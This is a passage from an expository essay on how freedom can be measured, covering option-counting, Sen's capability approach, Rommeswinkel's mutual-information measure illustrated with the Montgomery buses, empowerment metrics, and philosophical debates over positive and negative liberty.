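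Economists have argued about these rules mostly from examples and intuition. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants compared the insurance plans of two identical men who each needed a minor operation. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. They said which man had more freedom of choice and, separately, which plan was better all things considered.

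A simple count of the options best fitted the answers about freedom from 38% of participants, and 68% followed some rule that gave priority to the number of options. Only 3% followed a rule based on the preferences people might have. Whether a new option resembled the existing ones made little difference. When a plan gained a hospital almost the same as its existing two, 73% said that freedom increased, compared with 75% when the new hospital was clearly different. More than half (55%) said that even a terrible hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, increased freedom.

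Participants answered quite differently when asked which plan was better. When they compared a plan offering three mediocre hospitals with one offering a single excellent hospital, 69% said the first gave more freedom, but 73% thought the second was better. Freedom still mattered in these judgements. About 85% of participants at least once preferred a plan they thought offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's.

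These results are evidence against the claim that counting options offends common sense. They suggest that most people use "freedom" to mean the number of options and treat quality separately. This is close to the view of philosophers such as Ian Carter, who measure freedom by how much action is available. The results are weaker evidence about what a government should measure. Nobody in the survey saw more than three hospitals on one plan, so we don't know whether people would think a hundredth near-identical hospital added any freedom. The axiom that Foster blames for the counting rule also divided participants. When one man had a single good hospital and the other had a single worse one, 55% said the two were equally free and 42% said the man with the better hospital was freer.

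### Capabilities

Sen's own proposal, the *capability approach*, changes what counts as an option. Its basic units are *functionings*, the things a person can be or do, such as being well nourished, being able to read or taking part in community life. A person's *capability set* contains every combination of functionings they could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the first has a well-nourished life in their capability set.

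Resources are a poor guide to capability because people differ in what they can do with them. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who can ride it and none to someone who can't. Sen's formal version, from 1985, writes the capability set of person $i$ as

$$Q_i = \{\, f(c(x)) : x \in X_i,\; f \in F_i \,\}$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of bundles of goods the person can get, $c$ lists the useful characteristics of each bundle, and $F_i$ is the set of ways the person can turn those characteristics into functionings. Two people may have the same $X_i$, which includes a bus pass. If one uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps, their $F_i$ differ, and the pass lets only the other person get to work. A ramp would enlarge the wheelchair user's capability set without changing their income.

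Replacing goods with functionings doesn't remove the earlier difficulties, because we still have to compare sets of possible lives, and those sets may be infinite. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, argue that we then shouldn't measure freedom by the number of options, since a set of three lives may offer more real variety than an infinite set. They propose measuring the diversity of the options together with how the person values them. This accounts for both the blue car and the dismal option, but someone must still decide how much variety is worth a given loss of quality.

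Combining functionings into one score also requires weights. Suppose one person scores 0.9 for health and 0.5 for education, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, both average 0.7. If health counts for 60%, the first person scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. If education counts for 60%, the second scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. More accurate data on either person would not determine which weights are right.

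The United Nations' Human Development Index, the best-known index inspired by the capability approach, gives equal weight to health, education and income. Equal weighting is simple and easy to defend in public, but it is still a value judgement. The index also measures what people have achieved rather than what they could have chosen, so it would not distinguish someone who is fasting from someone who has no food.

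The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities that every government should secure. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities and their weights to public discussion. He was also willing to leave some comparisons open. If the weights that people find acceptable for health range from 40% to 60%, neither of the two people above is clearly better off. A third person who scores 0.9 for health and 0.8 for education is better off than both under any weight in that range.

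## How can freedom be measured when people's choices affect one another?

Most of the economists' measures assume that a person can have any option in their opportunity set. When people affect one another, there may be no such set. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, give the example of a badly paid worker who is free to join a strike. If many colleagues join, the worker may get a pay rise, but if few do, the worker may lose their job. The worker can choose whether to strike but can't choose the pay rise, so it is unclear whether the pay rise belongs in their opportunity set.

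According to Rommeswinkel's *Measuring Freedom in Games* (2021), Pattanaik showed in 1994 that this problem affects measures based on opportunity sets even in a simple economy where people trade goods. Prices determine what each person can afford, but they also depend on what everyone wants, including that person. A perfectly competitive market is an exception, because it has so many buyers that no single one can affect prices.

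Counting actions instead of outcomes would avoid the problem, but it would count ten buttons wired to one bell as ten options. Pattanaik and Xu point out that people value a choice of actions because they hope to influence what happens.

### Freedom in the rules of the game

A *game form* lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. It is a game without the players' preferences. Pattanaik and Xu consider several ways to assess a person's freedom in a game form. One is to list the outcomes that each of the person's strategies leaves possible. Another is to list the outcomes the person could reach in response to each combination of strategies the others might choose.

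One of their abstract examples has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. Whichever move a player makes, they may win, lose or draw. The same is true of a rigged game in which the opponent decides the result. The first method therefore can't distinguish the two games, although the player seems to have more influence in rock-paper-scissors. The second method can, because in rock-paper-scissors the player could have had any of the three results against any move by the opponent.

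But to use that influence, the player would have to know the opponent's move. If the opponent moves at random, nothing the player does changes the chance of winning, so the player's empowerment is zero in both games. If the player could see the opponent's move first, their empowerment would be $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits in rock-paper-scissors and still zero in the rigged game.

Pattanaik and Xu's third method counts only what the person could get given what the others will actually do. This requires predicting everyone's behaviour, usually by finding an equilibrium, and some games have no equilibrium or several. Pattanaik and Xu concluded in 2006 that nobody had a compelling way to model a person's influence over outcomes in such situations.

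*Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) ranks game forms directly by how much freedom they give a person. Giving other people more options can reduce that person's freedom, as when a new law lets the neighbours hunt in the forest where the person goes walking. It can also increase the person's freedom, as when a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too. Combined with other axioms, the assumption that more options for others never reduce a person's freedom leads to comparing game forms by the best outcome the person could get. Assuming instead that they never increase it leads to comparing game forms by the best outcome the person can guarantee.

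The two rankings can differ. Suppose one town's only restaurant bans smoking, while another town's has a smoking area. A tolerant non-smoker is happiest when the other diner smokes a little, but prefers no smoking to a room full of smoke. The second town ranks higher on the best evening she could have, but lower on the evening she is guaranteed.

Bervoets accepts that both rankings are too extreme, since free speech, for example, can lead to useful debate as well as insults. Each ranking also depends on a single outcome. When there is only one person, both rankings value a menu by its best option, so Foster's Jill would again lose nothing if every career except engineering closed to her.

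The later paper *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets 2009) drops preferences and counts how many outcomes a strategy leaves open. One of its rankings uses the count for the person's most predictable strategy and treats a lower count as better. But a prisoner whose every day is the same has perfect predictability and little freedom, so predictability is at most one part of freedom, as Bervoets says.

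Matthew Braham's 2006 measure covers one outcome at a time. A person's *specific freedom* to bring about $x$ is the probability that $x$ happens given that they choose it. This is essentially a goal-attainment capability without the discount. Suppose the library in the four-door building has one chair, and another reader takes it on 40% of days. Someone who wants to sit there has a specific freedom of 0.6 to do so.

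Braham also linked negative freedom to powerful coalitions, groups whose members can together secure an outcome. On this view, a person is free to do something when they belong to a coalition that can bring it about, and the other members may contribute just by not interfering. Neither reader can be sure of the chair alone, for example, but the two can secure it for one of them if the other leaves it free. This account shows how much one person's freedom depends on other people's restraint, but it doesn't provide a way to combine the numbers for the library, the kitchen and everything else.

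### What the policy maker ranks

Rommeswinkel's theorem provides a way to combine them. It concerns a policy maker who must choose between institutions from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who will occupy which role. The policy maker also doesn't know anyone's preferences, but has information about how people in each role tend to behave. The policy maker ranks *processes*, Rommeswinkel's term for a game form together with this information.

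Unlike Rommeswinkel's approach, Bervoets's ignores what other people are likely to do. Bervoets argues that if my neighbours' options stay the same, a change in their preferences shouldn't affect my freedom. Rommeswinkel replies with the example of a player who could either damage or strengthen democratic institutions. We may judge that power very differently depending on which we expect the player to do.

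The policy maker also decides which differences between outcomes matter for each role. The model requires that different people's strategies be statistically independent. If bus passengers walked on exactly the days when drivers were in a bad mood, both would appear to control who rides. Something, such as hot weather, must connect their choices, and the model has to include it.

The ranking has to satisfy six axioms:

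1. *Rationality.* The policy maker can compare any two processes, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. *Continuity.* Small changes in behaviour don't cause jumps in the ranking.
3. *Outcome equivalence.* Two processes rank equally if the strategies people actually use have the same probabilities and lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
4. *Lottery independence.* Where nobody has any influence, the policy maker treats the process as an ordinary lottery and follows the standard rules of expected value.
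5. *Strategy independence.* The value of letting a person make one choice, instead of leaving it to chance, doesn't depend on their other choices.
6. *Subprocess monotonicity.* Improving one part of a process improves the whole, provided that the outcomes in that part don't also occur elsewhere.

Some of these axioms are easy to dispute. Lottery independence rules out a policy maker who minds when outcomes depend on gender but not when they depend on race. Someone who thinks a person's last remaining choice is especially valuable would reject strategy independence. The condition in the sixth axiom prevents an absurd result. Suppose the policy maker considers a rule that everyone must sit on the bus just as good as a rule that everyone must stand. Without the condition, the policy maker would have to be indifferent to replacing "sit" with "stand" in a choice between the two, even though this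 would leave standing as the only option.

### The theorem

If there are enough distinct outcomes that the policy maker cares about, the six axioms hold exactly when the ranking follows

$$U = \sum_i \left( \sum_x p_i(x)\,v_i(x) \;+\; d_i\, I(S_i; X_i) \right)$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ for someone in role $i$, and $v_i(x)$ is the value the policy maker places on that outcome. $S_i$ is the strategy a person in the role uses, $X_i$ is the outcome they get, and $d_i$ is a constant. The first term is an expected value. The second is the mutual information between strategies and outcomes, which Rommeswinkel interprets as freedom.

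The first term comes mainly from lottery independence. Strategy independence then implies that the value of control is an average over strategies, weighted by how often people use them. The logarithm in mutual information comes mainly from subprocess monotonicity, which requires the value of control to add up when one choice leads to another.

Suppose a third of commuters walk to work, a third take the bus and give up their seat when told to, and a third take the bus and refuse. If everyone gets the outcome they choose, the mutual information is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. We can also calculate it in two stages. The choice between walking and taking the bus accounts for 0.918 bits, because commuters split one third to two thirds. The choice about the seat is 1 bit, but only two thirds of commuters face it, so it adds 0.667 bits. The total is again 1.585 bits.

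The theorem shows that a policy maker who accepts the axioms and gives any weight to control must measure it by mutual information. It doesn't prove that control is valuable, because the constant $d_i$ can be negative, or zero if the policy maker cares only about outcomes.

The formula uses the behaviour that the policy maker expects rather than maximising over strategies, so it resembles effective rather than potential empowerment. This follows from the outcome equivalence axiom, which gives no weight to strategies that nobody uses. Rommeswinkel defends the axiom on practical grounds, since nobody could list every strategy that is possible in principle, such as a passenger building their own vehicle.

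When one person fully controls the outcome, the measure reduces to the entropy Suppes proposed, so the score is again zero for a town where everyone chooses the library. But the measure doesn't reward randomness in an individual's behaviour. If each quarter of the town always takes a different one of the four doors, the score is 2 bits. If everyone picks a door by rolling a four-sided die, the score is zero, because they all use the same strategy. A day's records would look the same in both towns. Rommeswinkel calls this the central difficulty in applying the measure to observed behaviour and says experiments would be needed to identify the strategies.

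### The Montgomery bus

Rommeswinkel illustrates the measure with a simplified model of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A passenger can walk to work or wait for the bus. The driver can stop or drive past. If the driver drives past, the passenger can walk and arrive late or cancel the trip. On board, the driver tells the passenger to give up their seat to a white passenger. If the passenger refuses, the driver can let them stay seated or call the police, and a passenger who is arrested also loses their job.

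The table compares Rommeswinkel's freedom measure with the passenger's empowerment in the version where a third of passengers walk, a third yield and a third refuse. It counts only these three strategies.

| What happens | Freedom measure (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver always stops, and passengers who refuse keep their seats | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| The driver passes by half the time, and the passenger then walks | 1.252 | 1.272 |
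| The same, but walking late counts as the same outcome as walking at once | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| The driver always stops, police arrest everyone who refuses, and a third still refuse | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Nobody refuses any more, and passengers split evenly between walking and yielding | 1 | 1.585 |
| Nobody refuses any more, and those who used to refuse now yield | 0.918 | 1.585 |

When the driver passes by half the time, passengers who wanted to ride often end up walking, so we can infer less about their strategies from their outcomes. The uncertainty about the outcome is 1.918 bits, of which 0.667 remain once we know the strategy. Knowing the strategy therefore removes 1.252 bits of uncertainty, but only if arriving late counts as a separate outcome. A policy maker who considers the delay unimportant would calculate less than half that figure for the same behaviour.

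The full model also includes race, which is a matter of chance from behind the veil. Suppose half the passengers are Black and all of them yield, while all the white passengers keep their seats. The outcomes split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit. But race alone determines who sits, so the freedom measure is zero. This is an advantage over measuring only the variety of outcomes. Unlike Gabor's measure, the freedom measure also doesn't require an investigator to choose a list of social factors beyond those in the model.

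### When passengers stop refusing

Arresting everyone who refuses doesn't lower the passengers' freedom score, as long as they go on refusing. Jail follows from refusal as reliably as keeping the seat did, and no other strategy leads to it. The score would also stay at 1.585 bits if the police arrested half of the refusers at random, because keeping the seat and going to jail would both still happen only after a refusal.

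The example with race gives an even stranger result. If one Black passenger in a hundred refused and went to jail, the score would rise from zero to about 0.04 bits, and if half of them did, to 0.5 bits. Rommeswinkel acknowledges that the measure does not account for how good or bad the outcomes are.

The score falls, to 1 bit or 0.918 bits in the table, only when fear changes people's behaviour. This dependence on behaviour has some merit. On December 1, 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger, and the police arrested her. A count of her options would include both yielding and refusing. Yet passengers in general had little freedom on these buses, and Rommeswinkel cites as evidence that only a handful of women dared to refuse. A measure based on behaviour at least falls when intimidation works, whereas empowerment stays at 1.585 bits however frightened the passengers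 are.

But intimidation lowers the score only when it makes passengers comply, which seems a serious fault in a measure of freedom. Passengers who still refuse after the arrests begin have already lost the option of refusing and going to work as usual. The score also falls by the same amount if passengers stop refusing because they have come to prefer standing.

A policy maker can account for the arrests in the other term of the formula by giving jail a much lower value than a seat. The overall ranking would then fall as soon as the arrests began. But the theorem doesn't determine how low that value should be, so the result depends on the policy maker's opinion of jail rather than on any loss of control.

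Pattanaik and Xu describe a woman who has just gained the legal right to go out alone, but whose husband would punish her for doing so. In one version of the case, she would prefer to stay at home even without the threat. In the other, she would go out if it weren't for the threat. Pattanaik and Xu think the husband actually violates her right only in the second version, although the first troubles them too, because her preferences might change. She stays at home in both, so telling them apart requires information about her preferences as well as her behaviour under the threat.

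Comparing behaviour with and without a threat would help. Suppose threats stop all the women in a society from going out alone. If half of them would go out alone without the threats, the threats reduce the freedom measure from 1 bit to zero. But if all of them would, the measure is zero either way. The measure therefore fails to register the threat when everyone wants to do what the threat prevents, which is surely one of the clearest cases of lost freedom.

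Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, develops measures in which options can be more or less accessible to a person, not just open or closed. If we applied these to the bus, refusing could count for less as soon as the arrests began, whether or not anyone gave in. We would then have to estimate how hard it was for passengers to refuse, which their choices alone don't reveal.

### Taxes and freedom

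Rommeswinkel also applies the measure to an economy with production and taxes, a problem close to the one Pattanaik posed. People in the model differ in tastes and productivity. A strategy is a complete plan for how much to work and consume under any conditions, and each person's tastes determine their plan. Freedom is the mutual information between these plans and what people end up with, so chance variations in productivity and in the quality of goods reduce freedom.

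The best tax depends on which outcomes the policy maker counts:

- If only consumption matters, a flat tax is best. A progressive tax reduces the effect of luck on how much people consume, but it also makes people with different tastes consume more similar amounts.
- If only work matters, a progressive tax can increase freedom. It should be steeper when changes in productivity mostly affect individuals, and flatter when they affect the whole economy.
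- If the combination of work and consumption matters, the tax makes no difference. Only uncertainty about the quality of goods reduces freedom, so product standards would help.

In the last case, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{(1-\eta)^2\,\sigma_\delta^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\alpha^2$ measures how much tastes vary, $\sigma_\delta^2$ measures how much quality varies, and $\eta$ describes how quickly people tire of extra consumption. This has the same form as the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise, with tastes as the signal and quality as the noise. It implies that people become freer when their tastes grow more varied, even if what they can buy stays the same.

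## Do any of these numbers measure positive liberty?

People use "positive freedom" to mean two different things. Some mean ability, so that a person is free to do whatever they can do. Defences of Sen's capability approach generally assume this view. Berlin meant self-mastery, which the smoker driving to the tobacconist lacks, even though they are able to drive to the station instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (June 2026 revision) calls the first use somewhat confusing, because ability is so different from what Berlin had in mind. Specialists also disagree about the labels. Matthew Kramer identifies freedom with ability but classes this view as negative, while John Christman's account of positive liberty is partly independent of ability.

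Empowerment and individual power both belong to the first use, since they measure the ability to bring about results or attain goals. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham included "autonomous" in the name of individual power to mean that the person can freely choose which goal to reach. But the formula takes each goal as given, regardless of how the person came to have it.

### Having options and using them

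The philosopher Charles Taylor defended positive liberty in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), first published in 1979. He distinguished an *opportunity concept* of freedom, which concerns what a person could do, from an *exercise concept*, which concerns whether the person actually directs their own life. According to Cote, Taylor thinks that we experience some of our desires as higher than others. On this view, someone whose own failings drive them towards ends they consider base is less free, however many options they have.

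Other philosophers doubt that positive liberty is a separate concept. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner argued that self-mastery adds nothing new, because overcoming an inner obstacle is still removing a constraint, but that self-realisation does. Nelson (2005), in *Liberty: One Concept Too Many?*, argued that self-realisation adds nothing new either. If a person has all the means to do something, wants to do it, and has no desire not to, they do it. So if we count every inner obstacle as a constraint, the complete absence of constraints is the same as the exercise of freedom, and MacCallum's formula covers both.

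Christman's reply, *Saving positive freedom* (2005), argues that Nelson confuses a dispute about concepts with one about moral and political principles, and that autonomy is a distinctively positive idea. Nelson's argument also seems to imply that a person torn between two good careers is unfree to pursue either, which is hard to accept. The dispute matters less for measurement than one might expect, though. A measure has to represent a craving somewhere, whether we call it a constraint or a failure of self-direction, and the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ don't represent it.

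Potential and effective empowerment look like a mathematical version of Taylor's contrast. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from that state. This might suggest that potential empowerment counts the options open to a person and effective empowerment shows whether the person uses them properly.

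To test this, suppose two people in the four-door room take the kitchen door every morning. One is a smoker who keeps cigarettes there and has resolved many times to quit. The other is a cook who has thought carefully about what to do in life and is practising for an exam. All four doors work, so each person has 2 bits of potential empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) defines effective empowerment for a person's actual behaviour and shows that it can't exceed the uncertainty about the person's next action. The smoker's and the cook's behaviour never varies, so each has zero bits of effective empowerment.

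Neither number distinguishes the smoker from the cook. Effective empowerment measures how much a person's behaviour varies and how well the results reflect it, whereas Taylor's exercise concept is about why the person acts as they do. Someone who rolled a die every morning would score 2 bits but have no more self-mastery than the smoker. If Nelson is right about what complete freedom involves, the freest person would score zero, because someone with no inner or outer obstacles would predictably do the one thing they wanted to do. Directed information is also zero for anyone who pursues a known goal by a fixed rule.

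The measures that use goals can do better:

| Measure (bits) | Smoker | Cook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential empowerment | 2 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment | 0 | 0 |
| Goal revelation, if a goal is what the person resolves to do | 0 | 2 |
| Individual power, if a goal is what the person resolves to do | 0 | 2 |
| Individual power, if a goal is whatever the person most craves | 2 | 2 |

The smoker would end up in the kitchen even after resolving to go to the library, so the kitchen is the only goal they can attain. The cook would go to the library if they had resolved to. But the measure separates the two people only if "goal" means a resolution. If it means the strongest urge, both score 2 bits, because a smoker who craved the library would go there. The formulas allow either meaning, and a model trained on behaviour alone would probably learn to treat the strongest urge as the goal.

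### A weak will

Cote's thesis develops a measure for cases like the smoker's. Every night for a week, Willy and Regina can each complete job applications, solve logic problems, work on essays or go out with friends. Both would love to go out, but they have urgent deadlines and have resolved to work. Regina reliably does what she resolves to do, while Willy usually gives in. Most economists' measures rank them as equally free because they have the same four options. Cote thinks this is a mistake, because Willy is less able to do three of the four.

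Cote defines an option's *accessibility* as the probability that a person does it if they intend to. An opportunity set then contains each option to a degree between 0 and 1, and the simplest measure of freedom adds up these degrees. This equals a goal-attainment capability without the discount, so individual power with an exponent of 1 is the logarithm of Cote's total.

Suppose that Regina always succeeds, and that Willy goes out whenever he intends to work but fails. The last column below gives the capacity of the channel from *intentions*, rather than actions, to outcomes.

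| Situation | Cote's total | Individual power, exponent 1 | Individual power, exponent 2 | Empowerment | Capacity from intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regina | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Willy, who works 80% of the time when he intends to | 3.4 | 1.77 | 1.55 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Willy, who works 40% of the time when he intends to | 2.2 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Willy, whose friends are out of town | 3 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |

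Empowerment gives Willy and Regina the same score because it assumes that an agent can carry out any action it selects. Starting the channel at the intention instead of the action is enough to account for weakness of will.

The last row illustrates one of Cote's more surprising claims, that losing an option can make a person freer. With his friends away, Willy has only three options but can rely on himself to do any of them. For the weaker Willy, their absence raises every score except empowerment. For the Willy who succeeds 80% of the time, whether he gains or loses power depends on the exponent. Their absence lowers Cote's total and individual power with an exponent of 1, but slightly raises individual power with an exponent of 2.

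A critic could say that temptation makes Willy's options less pleasant but no less available. Cote answers that this confuses how much freedom a person has with how much they enjoy it. Some people value a struggle, as Nietzsche did, and might prefer Willy's week to Regina's, but Willy would still be less likely to do what he intended. Another critic might count only the options that a person is certain to carry out. Cote replies that nobody would then be free to do anything, because nobody is ever certain to succeed.

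Surroundings matter as well as character. In another of Cote's examples, Perseus and Cassandra have both completed treatment for cocaine addiction, and they have equally strong wills and the same options. Perseus returns to a flat where he regularly sees reminders of the drug. Cassandra moves to another part of town, which makes staying clean more accessible to her. A measure based only on the person, or only on the list of options, would miss this difference.

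The difficulty is knowing what someone intends, and when. Cote cites the philosopher Richard Holton's observation that people who give in to temptation often change their minds first. For example, a smoker who has sworn to quit decides that one cigarette won't hurt, and then smokes it. If we record the intention at breakfast, the smoker has failed to act on it, but if we record it just before they light the cigarette, they have done what they intended, and smoking and abstaining may both look fully accessible.

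### The contented slave

If liberty meant having no obstacles to what one wants, a slave could become free by giving up every desire that slavery frustrates. Berlin compared this to ending the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg. Defenders of negative liberty avoid the problem by counting obstacles to whatever a person *might* want. Some defenders of positive liberty accept that the contented slave is free, which most people find very hard to believe.

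Empowerment and individual power both work well in the basic case. Suppose a slave-owner bolts every door except the kitchen's. The slave then has zero bits of empowerment, and zero bits of individual power if the four rooms are the listed goals. Neither number changes if the slave stops wanting to go to the library. Individual power uses possible goals instead of actual ones, so a person's score doesn't rise when they learn to want less.

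That protection disappears if we weight goals by how likely the person is to have them, as Heitzig and Potham suggest a robot might do. When all four rooms are equally likely to be the goal, the slave's average chance of attaining it is 25%. If the slave comes to want the kitchen 97% of the time, that average rises to 97%, although the doors haven't changed.

Measures that use only records of behaviour have a similar problem. A slave who now wants only the kitchen attains their goal every day. If an analyst entered this 100% success rate into the satisfaction floor, with a chance rate of 25%, the result would be 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. This would be wrong, because the formula assumes all four goals are equally common. But the analyst couldn't correct it by reweighting the records, since they contain no days when the slave wanted anything else.

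Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, thinks the real problem is why the slave's desires changed. He describes a Tibetan monk who has spent years meditating in one room while others bring food, and who will never want to leave. Christman argues that if someone chains the door, the monk is as free as before. But a slave who stopped wanting to leave because of the chains is still unfree, since the chains frustrate desires that the slave formed freely and then lost under pressure.

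If each person could otherwise stay or leave, the chains reduce empowerment from 1 bit to zero in both cases. Richard Arneson would at least partly agree with this result, since he denies that even a self-reflective change of desires makes a slave freer. The result seems right as a measure of options, because the monk might still change his mind. But the two cases are very different in terms of self-government, and the calculation doesn't distinguish them.

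### Where desires come from

Christman's main example is a woman whose upbringing taught her that women should only ever be humble companions to their husbands. She moves to a country where women have many opportunities, and her abusive husband tells her that she may leave whenever she likes. She stays because she wants to. No one is stopping her, and she isn't weak-willed, since she does what she intends. Her potential empowerment could be high, and so could her individual power, provided the model predicts that she would succeed in leaving if that were her goal.

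In Christman's view she is unfree because of how she acquired her desires. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they meet four conditions:

1. They were in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. They didn't resist its development when they attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
3. Their lack of resistance didn't result from anything that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless they autonomously chose to expose themselves to it.
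4. Their reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, which means that they involve no obvious inconsistency.

These conditions don't restrict what the person may want. Someone who chose a life of obedience after considering real alternatives could be free, while someone whose family indoctrinated them into the same life would not be.

The fourth condition also applies to the smoker, who acts on one desire while another opposes it. But it is a crude test for weakness of will, because a strict reading might make Regina unfree too, since she also wants to go out. Cote suggests the opposite problem, that Willy and Regina might both count as fully autonomous on a later version of Christman's account. Either way, we would need something like Cote's probabilities to distinguish Willy from Regina.

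To register manipulation, a formal measure would need a model of how goals arise. Current measures treat goals as inputs. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, the person's goal comes from a fixed set of probabilities, which nothing the robot does can alter. This means that a robot can't raise the score by making people easier to please, but also that manipulating their goals would not lower it. A fuller model would include a table such as

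$$P(g \mid e, m)$$

where $g$ is the person's goal, $e$ is their own experience and $m$ is what other people did to influence them.

We could use such a table to calculate how much influence one person has over another's goals. Suppose a relative picks one of the four rooms at random and praises it for years, until the person wants to go there and nowhere else. The relative has 2 bits of influence over the person's goal. This number doesn't distinguish indoctrination from education, because a good teacher might have just as much influence if pupils came to want whichever room the teacher gave them honest reasons to prefer.

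Christman's conditions suggest adding the probability that a person would keep a desire after understanding how they came to have it. In some cases a researcher could estimate this by telling people what had shaped their desires and asking again later what they want. This is hardest when the conditioning also taught people to approve of it. Christman's third condition excludes these cases, but someone would have to decide which influences inhibit reflection. Drugs are a fairly clear case, while a strict religious upbringing is not. Christman also assumes that the adults in question were not manipulated as children, which he admits is highly artificial. The woman in the main example doesn't fit this assumption, although Christman thinks people can look back and judge the practices that formed them.

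Cote's measure captures some manipulation but may miss the most successful kind. Cote imagines a corporation that uses subliminal messages to create desires like an addict's, then triggers them whenever it wants to influence people's behaviour. People who resolve to resist will often fail, so their options become less accessible. But if the messages also remove the wish to resist, people will succeed in doing what they intend, and accessibility may not fall.

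### Who decides which goals count?

Berlin thought positive liberty could be abused in the following way. We start with a divided person, like the smoker, and call the part that reflects and plans the true self. We then notice that some people are more rational than others and may know better what someone's true self wants. Forcing the smoker to quit now looks like liberation. Finally, we identify the true self with something larger than the individual, such as a church or a state. A ruler can then, in Berlin's words, "bully, oppress, torture in the name, and on behalf, of their 'real' selves" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

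A list of goals can lead to the same abuse. Suppose a designer decides that nobody's true self wants to smoke and leaves the kitchen off the list. Individual power is 1.585 bits with all four doors open, and it stays at 1.585 bits after someone bolts the kitchen door, even though the smoker has lost a room they enter every day. Giving the kitchen a very small weight would have nearly the same effect and would be harder to notice.

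A list that includes more than a person currently wants is much less dangerous than one that omits something they want. Adding the library to the contented slave's list makes the bolted library door count as a loss, whatever the slave says, while leaving the kitchen off the smoker's list hides a loss that the smoker would complain about. A reasonable safeguard would be to let people add goals to their own lists but not let anyone else remove them, though adding many variations of one goal can still distort the total.

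Counting every possible goal makes the measure almost useless. The four rooms can form 15 goals, such as "the kitchen" or "the kitchen or the library". A person with four reliable doors can attain all 15, which gives 3.91 bits. With the library bolted they can still attain 14, or 3.81 bits, and a person who can enter only the kitchen can attain eight, or 3 bits. In a world with any finite number of states, a person who can bring about just one of them scores less than 1 bit below someone who can bring about any of them. Christman raises a related objection to judging constraints by every possible desire. The books on a shelf would count as a constraint because in a fire they might block the only way out.

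Making each state a single goal avoids these overlapping combinations, but a designer could still impose a view of people's true selves by describing some parts of life in great detail and others hardly at all. Neither Heitzig and Potham's coverage rule nor their axioms prevent this.

Even with a perfectly fair list, the scores still depend on the model of the person, and Willy's case shows why this is troubling. If he works only 40% of the time when he means to, keeping him away from his friends raises his score on every measure in the table except ordinary empowerment. An official could bar him from the pub and report that he is now freer. As Cote acknowledges, Willy might object that this denies him the chance to overcome temptation himself. Willy asking his friends to stay away is importantly different from an official deciding it for him, but both could leave him with the same options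 and therefore the same scores.

Christman replies to Berlin that the conditions for autonomy don't depend on having the right values, and that the only rationality they require is internal consistency. To justify interfering on those grounds, an outsider would have to understand the structure of a person's beliefs and desires better than the person does, which Christman considers practically impossible. This argument is weaker against a system built around detailed models of how people behave than it was in 1991. It also doesn't rule out gentler interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a state might still tax people to promote more reflective choices, and that some liberals would object even to this. They think respecting people means taking their choices at face value, so if a measure omits inner constraints, they would see that as a reason to use it.

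## Can these numbers measure freedom from interference and domination?

Negative liberty doesn't depend on a person's inner life, so it should be easier to measure than self-mastery. But on Berlin's view only obstacles that other people create make someone unfree, and empowerment is the same whoever or whatever closed a door. If pushing on a blocked door doesn't count as an action, the person has 1.585 bits of empowerment whether a neighbour locked the library door or a snowdrift blocked it. Individual power is also the same in both cases.

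### Does it matter who closed the door?

Most defenders of negative liberty think of freedom as a relation between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone trapped indoors by a snowdrift is unable to leave but not unfree to leave. The same is true of someone who locks the door from the inside and destroys the key. The difference matters partly because freedom may have value apart from ability. Respecting people includes leaving them unobstructed, so they may reasonably object to a ban on something they couldn't have done anyway, as a man who can't climb might resent a law that forbids him to enter the mountains.

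G. A. Cohen, Philippe Van Parijs, Sen and others reject the distinction and treat every inability as a lack of freedom. They argue that the distinction has no principled basis and may reflect an ideological bias that makes natural disadvantages seem less important. Someone who needs a book from the library can't get it in either case. On this view, empowerment correctly gives both cases the same score.

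The source of an obstacle can also be hard to identify. Berlin classed poverty with natural disabilities, but Cohen pointed out that other people will stop someone who tries to take a jacket from a shop without paying. *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter 2007) makes the same point about air travel, since a ticket mainly makes it much less likely that someone will stop the passenger from boarding. Friedrich Hayek counted only obstacles that people create intentionally, so on his view a recession that nobody planned could leave people poorer without making them less free.

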